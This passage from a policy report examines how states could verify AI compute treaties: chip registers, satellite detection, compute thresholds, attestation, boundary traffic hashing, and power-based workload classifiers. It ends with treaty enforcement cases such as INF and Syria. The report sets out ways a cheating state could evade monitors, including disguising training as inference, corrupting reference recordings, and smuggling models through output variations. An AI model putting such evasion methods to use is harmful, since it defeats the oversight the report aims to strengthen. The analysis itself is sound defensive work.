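A perfect register of new chips would still leave out chips that a state hid before joining the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of this problem with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about three million. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would probably find more.

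Epoch has traced many more chips to their owners than to specific buildings. It has linked 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

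These records could help reveal military clusters. If B's defence ministry bought 20,000 chips through a contractor, the records might show the sale even if nobody knew where the chips had gone. A could then look for a site of the right size or ask B to declare the chips.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
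|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Nearly half of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but not smaller ones. A building for 10,000 H100 chips may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

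The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, because it comes from a test of one data-centre classifier. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

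Electricity records could also help reveal data centres, which use power steadily, while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and B's utilities would have to share their records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method raises false alarms. Without one, A could not know how suspicious to be of an unexplained 10-megawatt load.

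Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, but the number of candidates grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. At 500 visits a year, inspectors could see 1,325 sites in under three years. The same research gives an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which would take 20 to 60 years to visit at that rate. A hidden cluster might also be in a building that its owner doesn't call a data centre.

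People may be a better source of information than satellites about smaller sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, and offering asylum to them and their families. Suppliers of specialised cooling and electrical equipment could also report unusual orders. But a small site needs fewer staff and less equipment, so fewer people know about it, and a military site can employ people whose jobs already require secrecy.

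Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether tracking is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. They also exclude ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards. That is reasonable in a study of the most advanced AI, but it leaves out much of the hardware that could train or run a model for a drone.

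### How much computing does a military model need?

In practice, an H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them working together would perform 4 × 10^18, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. A state in a hurry would need a larger and more visible site. If the million unaccounted-for chips were all in one cluster, they could finish the same run in about three days, although a cluster of that size would draw a gigawatt and be extremely hard to hide.

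At the other end of the scale, one chip performs 10^20 FLOP in about three days. Armed forces seldom publish how they trained their targeting models, but the size of such a run can be estimated from its parts. Suppose a model needs 10^11 operations to look for vehicles in one image. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per image, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the developers have a million images and go through them 100 times, the total is

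3 × 10^11 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

One H100 could do this in 21 hours. The inputs to this estimate are invented, and a real model that handled several sensors and bad weather might need far more computation. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, eight H100s could finish in eleven days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

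Legal and proposed thresholds are far above this:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on one chip | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recognition (invented example) | 3 × 10^19 | 21 hours | 8 seconds |
| Lowest proposed ban | 10^24 | 79 years | 3 days |
| EU threshold for extra duties | 10^25 | 790 years | 29 days |
| Californian and New York threshold | 10^26 | 7,900 years | 290 days |
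| Highest proposed ban | 10^27 | 79,000 years | 8 years |

The proposed bans come from four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. None was written to control drones. To cover the vehicle-recognition run, negotiators would have to reduce the lowest of these limits by a factor of more than 30,000. The limit would then also cover much ordinary work in universities and small companies.

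Adapting a civilian model can take even less computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text). Training a language model of seven billion parameters on 100 million tokens of an army's own reports would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or three hours on one chip. The company that built the original model may have used a large, declared data centre, but inspectors there would have seen an ordinary commercial training run.

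Running the finished model on a drone is no easier to detect. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer, which a register of data-centre chips would probably not include. A treaty could extend the register to such computers, but similar ones are useful in robots, cameras and vehicles, so the register would have to track a great many civilian devices.

Tracking could therefore help with two kinds of military AI: large general models that an army trains from scratch, perhaps to analyse intelligence or plan operations, and large classified clusters, whatever their owners use them for. If B built a cluster with 50,000 chips, A could notice the purchases, the power supply and the cooling equipment, even if B declared nothing. A would need other methods to establish what the cluster was running.

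The connection to autonomous weapons is weak in either case. B could own a huge cluster and keep an officer in charge of every strike, or train an autonomous drone on a desktop computer. Tracking could support a treaty on large military models or clusters, but it would give false reassurance about a promise of human control because it would monitor the wrong computers.

### Why fixed thresholds lose their meaning

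Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a threshold that covers the leading models today may miss them later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, mainly discusses which measurements AI companies could use to slow down together. It also states that improved algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, making the total computing used in a training run a much weaker indicator of what a model can do.

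Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, including some among the most capable in the world. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above that level. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering them to 10^25.

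Estimates of the speed of this change vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, cites an earlier finding that the computing needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year up to 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slower rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the faster rates, the same drop would take seven to ten months.

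Negotiators could build regular reductions in the compute threshold into a treaty, but each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10,000 chips 290 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1,000 chips the same time. The smaller site uses about one megawatt and looks much like a supermarket from above. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and no satellite could pick out a cluster close to that size. Checking compliance would then depend mostly on the register of new chips and on how many chips states had hidden before it began.

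Splitting a large run across sites also weakens a threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out such a run together over a network. This is one reason the report prefers tracking chips to searching for data centres, since an inspector who knows where all the chips are does not need to find one large site.

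*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and guessed that the strongest still took more than 10^26 FLOP.

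A small secret project may also benefit less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites evidence that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs, and notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Developers have to test them at scale, which takes chips. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because of the experiments and other work around a final training run. His figures therefore count more against a limit on single training runs than against a limit on how many chips a state may own.

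The erosion matters for the large military models that tracking could otherwise reach, but hardly for drones, whose models were already below every proposed threshold. A treaty could limit what the large models can do instead of how much computing went into them. Kaplan's article discusses measures of this kind, including pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan points out that this measure misses improvements from the later training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 model but scored lower on a broad index of capabilities.

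Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, some by outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit such evaluators. An army would find it much harder to let a rival's experts test a classified model than to let them count its chips.

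## Can inspectors check what a data centre runs without learning its secrets?

Suppose states A and B have agreed to count their AI chips, and A's inspectors confirm that one of B's data centres holds 10,000. B then declares that 7,000 of them answer customers' questions, 2,500 train a language model for businesses and 500 are idle. The inspectors cannot confirm any of this by counting, because a chip looks the same whatever it runs.

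*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work happened as B describes it and that the chips did no other large job. B would have to declare its models' parameters, training data and code. Because this material is extremely sensitive, the paper proposes that machines examine it and give inspectors only the results.

### Rerunning samples of the work

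While a model trains, B's computers can save a snapshot of its parameters every hour and send A a hash of each snapshot. B cannot later replace a snapshot without detection, because the new one would not match the hash A already holds. A later picks an hour at random. B supplies the snapshot from the start of that hour, along with the data and code, and a separate set of computers repeats that hour of training. If the result matches the next snapshot, B probably did the work it declared.

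Inspectors do not have to rerun all of a site's work. A cluster of 100 similar chips could rerun 1 percent of it as fast as the site does it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about companies that pay others to train models, describes a way to take smaller samples. The operator stores hashes of the values that pass between blocks of the model, and the customer picks one block and a few training steps to rerun.

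Inspectors could check a model's answers in a similar way. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the operator commit to a record of the calculation behind an answer, then reveal a few randomly chosen entries. A full cryptographic proof would be stronger, but it can take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters.

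A rerun may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that inference often repeats exactly when the hardware, software and settings are the same. B would therefore have to log these details, or A would have to tolerate small differences that a cheat could exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that an operator might fake the results of training that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to catch.

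Both sides have to trust the computers that do the rerun. A needs them to report every mismatch, and B needs them not to leak its model. Under one proposal, A would supply and secure the chips while B controlled the room around them. B could search A's staff at the door, block radio signals with metal shielding and let out only a short answer such as "pass". The paper lists building such a cluster as an unfinished task, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Even if the cluster worked perfectly, it could rerun only the work that B had declared.

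### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a way to verify what software a chip is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current Nvidia systems. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Inspectors can check the signature and compare the measurement with that of a program they have approved. Encryption keeps the model and data hidden while the program runs.

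A measurement at launch shows which program started, but an approved training program may accept any data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests that chips also sign certificates linking each finished model to the code and data that produced it. Developers have released a limited version. In principle, this method is the most precise because the evidence comes from inside the chip.

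The drawback is how much A has to trust the chip and its maker. If A were China and B the United States, A would be relying on an American company to report American violations. B also owns the building, so it could tamper with the chips in private. A state that wanted to cheat might well attempt sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its connections, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, excludes these from the threats it considers.

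Older chips are even less secure. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves its main memory and its direct links to other chips unprotected, while the next generation encrypts both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The new chips may also have flaws, and manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory.

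Attestation has already worked between cooperating parties. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI safety confidentially. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Recording traffic at the site boundary

Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every data link between the site and the outside world. The device computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves. B stores the data and A receives only the hashes. A can later pick some of them and have B send the matching data to a trusted cluster, which checks whether the declared work explains it. If B had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with probability

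1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 0.96.

The device uses optical splitters instead of a processor that both sides would have to trust. The splitters divide a beam of light without any software and give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. B can see that A receives only hashes, and A can see whether B has altered them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result.

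B could still run undeclared work inside the site. The recording is meant to stop B from getting the results out unnoticed, but it may not always succeed, because small variations in a model's answers could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the operator of a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, B could use its 10,000 chips to smuggle out a 100-megabyte drone model in about seven minutes. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage. The design also assumes that data cannot leave the site any other way, such as on a storage device that someone carries out. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

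Network equipment could also restrict what the chips do. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests allowing fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. Inspectors would need to enter the building but would not need to see any code. The slow links could prevent a very large training run, but not the small runs used to train models for drones.

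### Measuring electric power

Chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. But the inspected party controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay old ones while the chip did something else.

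A probe around the power cable avoids this problem because A can own it. A would still have to make sure B did not tamper with the probe or supply power by another route. B would worry about what else the probe picked up, since researchers have used similar signals to recover the structure of AI models.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put such a probe on one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. Training is recognisable mainly by the step that updates the model's parameters, which never happens during inference.

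They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways. Each time, they taught the classifier three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the remaining one, in which training took up very little of the recording. Adding a rule for detecting a single parameter update raised this to at least 98 percent. The rule added no false alarms on the recordings used to tune it, but added some on others. In tests on four of the models, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

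A classifier can also mislabel legitimate work that was not in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on the disguises caught three runs that mixed training with inference, but it also labelled every recording of a model processing users' prompts as training. The version trained without them rarely made that mistake but missed one of the three runs completely.

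Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training, because it learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current data from one chip and set an alarm to sound when three of five consecutive readings looked unfamiliar. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, the shortest lasting five seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, and the model had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

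The method depends on a reference recording that A makes while B's chip runs the declared work. If the recording leaves out a legitimate task, the alarm will usually sound whenever the chip performs that task, so A will notice the mistake. But if B secretly does some training during the recording, the monitor can then classify training as normal. In one test, training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm's threshold, and the monitor then missed the best-hidden training run and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

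The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of compliance. A could test the monitor by running some known training and checking that the alarm sounds, but this might not be enough, because the corrupted monitor still detected nearly all undisguised training. The test would have to resemble the hidden training that A fears.

### From one chip to 10,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be manageable on a single chip. If all of B's chips raised false alarms at that rate, independently of one another, A would receive

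10,000 × 1/8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour,

or roughly one every three seconds.

The real number could be very different, because Kimpson observed only one alarm. If false alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours. For 10,000 chips, that is between about 30 and 6,300 alarms an hour.

The figure for busy chips is even less certain. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. Kimpson's monitor ran during less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day and raised no alarm in that time. The true alarm rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour for 10,000 busy chips. The alarms also might not be independent, since one software update could change every chip's power use and set off thousands of alarms at once.

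A would not have to investigate each alarm separately. In Kimpson's data, an idle chip spent at most about 0.1 percent of its time in alarm, so perhaps ten of 10,000 idle chips would be in alarm at any moment. An undeclared training run on 1,000 chips would therefore be obvious, but one on eight chips would not.

A single power meter for the whole site would raise fewer concerns about secrecy. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations, or about three a day. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of observations,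 but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing. The method has limits. Other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm, and the simulated training run used most of the site's power, whereas a run on eight chips would use too little to be detected.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that a chip did something unlike its declared work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. The inspecting party would need a second check that does not depend on the same power signal. For example, it could ask for the chip's records from the minute around the alarm and rerun that work in a trusted cluster. The rerun would test whether the declared work produced the recorded results and would have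 kept the chip busy for the whole minute.

At 1,100 alarms an hour, these reruns would keep about 18 chips busy. Inspectors' time would be the greater constraint, because if the second check failed to clear one false alarm in a hundred, they would have about 260 cases a day to investigate by hand.

### Why inspectors would combine methods

Power use is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100's energy use at between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in a common number format, depending mostly on the numbers involved. Hidden work in a more efficient format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

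Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of a chip's capacity. B could run it at the lowest energy cost while A had to allow for the highest, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the chip's normal capacity, the hidden work could reach

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power a chip draws apart from its calculations. The total can exceed one whole chip because the more efficient format also runs up to twice as fast. This is a theoretical maximum, and in a test the team hid work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity.

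If A also reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, the ceiling falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power reduce it to 0.059. But rerunning helps this much only if A knows how fast the chip's clock ran, and no method of finding that out is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about one full chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network recording, and physical sensors backed by reruns. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer can cover gaps in the others. Reruns could confirm that 2,500 of B's chips trained a business model but would not cover the 500 that B calls idle. A power meter could show that those 500 were busy. B would need staff to tamper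 with the meter, and one of them might reveal it.

The paper argues that a cheat will look for the weakest point, so strong checks on declared work are of little use if undeclared work is easy to hide. Adding layers of checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 30 percent of violations independently, together they miss only 2.7 percent. But reruns, traffic checks and alarm investigations might all use the same trusted cluster, in which case they would all fail if B compromised it.

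### Information barriers in warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, which detailed radiation measurements could reveal. An information barrier keeps the detector and its computer inside a shielded box and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The computer may test for an agreed attribute, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

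The inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged the light, and the owner has to trust that the box does not leak the measurements. One way to build that trust is to make two identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and one to take apart. A trusted cluster applies the same idea to AI by taking in B's model and data and returning a short answer. A power sensor could also sit in a sealed box that reports only whether the work matches the declaration.

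Kimpson compares the reference recording to a warhead template, which is hard to authenticate. For warheads, inspectors could address this problem by choosing one at random from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its defence. B has no similar reason to run honest work while A records a reference. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording under conditions that rule out training.

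Templates for AI would also go out of date faster than those for warheads, because a warhead's radiation changes slowly, while a data centre may run new software every week. In an exploratory test, a template made from a few minutes of recording on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same type of work on other days. Recording over several days should help, but B would get another chance to corrupt the template each time A renewed it.

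A data-centre monitor would also produce many more results than a warhead inspection, in which an inspector might see one light for each warhead. A monitor that reported on each of 10,000 chips every second would produce 864 million results a day. Less frequent reports would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but A would learn of a violation later and in less detail.

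### Can these methods identify a military model?

A treaty on military AI depends on what a model is for, which the power experiments did not try to measure. They distinguish training from inference, but ranking military targets and answering customer complaints are both inference. Training a model to recognise tanks may also look much like training one to recognise delivery vans.

| Method | What A could confirm | What A still would not know |
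|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | The chips probably trained a model | What the model does |
| Traffic recording | B's records match the data that crossed the boundary | What B's armed forces do with the results |
| Attestation | An approved program started on the chip | How B will use the finished model |
| Reruns and tests | Which data and code produced the model, and what it can recognise | Whether a drone will attack without an order |

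Reruns come closest because the trusted cluster would have the model and its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a rule on military models could restrict the use of weapons data. The cluster could search B's training data for pictures of tanks and report only whether it found any.

But such a search would not show whether the model selects targets, because the same model can highlight tanks for an operator or guide an autonomous attack. B could also train a general model on civilian pictures, pass every inspection, and then adapt the model elsewhere.

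Small military models would also be easy to miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes methods meant for thousands of chips running for months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Training the vehicle-recognition model from the earlier example would use less than 0.01 percent of the site's daily capacity. No experiment so far has come close to that precision across a whole data centre.

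The methods would be more useful for large models that B is willing to declare. Suppose B promises that a model advising its commanders will never recommend a nuclear launch. A trusted cluster could test the model without showing it to A, and attestation could later show that B was still using the same version. The tests might miss some situations, but A would at least know that B had not replaced the model, provided A received attested reports from the computers B's commanders actually use.

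B might refuse to provide those reports and exclude its classified sites from the treaty. It could then move any forbidden work to those sites. A cap on the number of excluded chips would limit this work, but 2,000 chips could still perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, enough to train a substantial model for analysing intelligence and many small models for drones.

A meter on the power line outside state B's data centre might reveal a large training run without giving state A access to the building or the code. But the meter could also show a surge in activity as B's commanders prepared for an attack, so B would have a reason to refuse it.

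## What happens when a party breaks the rules?

Suppose A's power meter detects a large training run at a data centre where B declared none. Even if the evidence is good, B can deny it, explain it away or refuse to discuss it. A's options then depend on the treaty's procedure and on who has the power to decide at each step.

### From a question to a penalty

Most disputes start with a request for clarification, in which one government tells another what it saw and asks for an explanation. If the answer is unconvincing, the two governments consult, often in a commission the treaty created for this purpose. Some treaties then allow an investigation. After that, someone has to make a finding, a formal judgement on whether the accused government broke the treaty.

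Responses to a finding range from mild to severe. The other parties can suspend some of B's rights under the treaty, such as its vote, or impose sanctions on its trade and officials. A can take countermeasures, which are actions that would normally breach its obligations to B but that international law permits in response to a violation. A can also leave the treaty. Governments often skip steps or take them in a different order.

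| Step | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Landmine convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Either party asks the other | Any party asks; the answer is due within 10 days | Any party asks through the UN; the answer is due within 28 days |
| Investigation | Inspections until 2001, then each side's own intelligence | OPCW inspectors | Experts, if a majority of the parties voting agrees |
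| Finding | Each government for itself | The member states, using the inspectors' reports | A meeting of the parties |
| Penalty | Each government for itself | Member states can suspend rights and refer the case to the UN | The meeting can suggest remedies |
| Notice to leave | Six months | 90 days | Six months, longer for a state at war |

In a treaty between two states, the commission can act only if both agree, so the accused state can block a joint finding. New START's commission worked this way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes what happened once Russia stopped cooperating. In January 2023 the U.S. State Department formally reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the commission. Russia suspended its participation a month later, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas.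 Russia's refusal of inspections was much easier to prove than a hidden warhead would have been.

Treaties with many parties usually have a governing body to judge the evidence. The IAEA, for example, has a board of 35 states, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions or use force itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action.

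### The Russian missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States first raised the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, with Moscow in 2013. In its July 2014 compliance report, the State Department found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a cruise missile with a banned range. American officials did not publicly name the missile until late 2017.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence and was reluctant to reveal how it had obtained that information. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave a fuller account. He said Russia had flown a missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal because the treaty allowed some long-range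 tests from fixed launchers, for missiles not meant for use on land. Russia used the two kinds of test together to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia denied the charge and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister, but the Americans stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish range. Russia made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

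The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. The United States then restricted trade with Russian companies involved with the disputed missile and began research on a similar one, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not build or test it. In December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Russia also suspended its obligations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as an example of an agreement of unlimited duration that ended because of withdrawal. Russia promised for a time not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped that promise in August 2025. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks.

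The United States responded gradually, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the American withdrawal from the treaty freed both sides to build the missiles. No neutral body ever ruled on the evidence. NATO governments accepted the American finding, but anyone inclined to believe Russia could point out that the raw intelligence was secret.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could lead to a similar dispute, because B could also combine tests that are legal on their own, such as target recognition supervised by an operator and unarmed flights without a radio link.

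### Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over gas attacks in its civil war. According to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026), Syria declared 26 sites, but the OPCW believed there were another 100.

The OPCW found it easier to establish that someone had used gas than to get permission to say who. Its fact-finding missions could report only whether an attack had involved chemicals. A separate team, run jointly with the UN, could name those responsible, but in November 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to extend the team's mandate. In June 2018, the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify perpetrators.

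In 2020, the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. L'Orient Today reports that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not comply.

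In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for election to the Council. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The motion needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes and got 85 percent. Newsday calls it the first such sanction against a member state. The suspension came four years after the attacks, and Syria kept all its obligations under the convention.

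The penalty did not expose the hidden weapons. They began to emerge after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. In October 2025 the Council approved faster destruction of any remaining weapons at the sites where inspectors found them (OPCW, 2025). The search was slow even with a cooperative government. The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors could not safely visit one military base holding undeclared items in 2025. They reached it in late January 2026.

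AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by May inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The member states also changed the conditions for lifting the penalty. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once it had completed every required measure. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore them earlier, "taking into account any progress made", and stated that this set no precedent. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* counts 67 sponsors for the decision, led by Qatar.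 Syria's state news agency reported that on 24 November the OPCW's head praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

Relaxing the condition made sense for a government that had not carried out the attacks and was handing over the evidence, but it may encourage a future violator to offer partial cooperation to regain its vote. Syria's case is encouraging for investigators because they named a culprit despite a great power's opposition. But Syria lost little from the suspension compared with what Assad thought the weapons were worth.

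### Leaving the landmine convention is not a violation

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland broke no rule by leaving the landmine convention, which allows a party to withdraw if it explains its reasons and gives six months' notice. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. The convention still bound each country during its notice period, so Finland would have violated it by laying anti-personnel mines in December 2025, but not in February 2026.

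Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment, notes that Lithuania also left the cluster munition convention in 2025, the first country to do so. Other parties can criticise such decisions, but they have nothing to investigate.

Ukraine's position is more doubtful. Under the landmine convention, a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected. Ukraine can argue that no one should expect it to give up mines during an invasion by a country that never joined. But the rule on wartime withdrawal has little force if a party can suspend a ban as soon as it needs the banned weapon.

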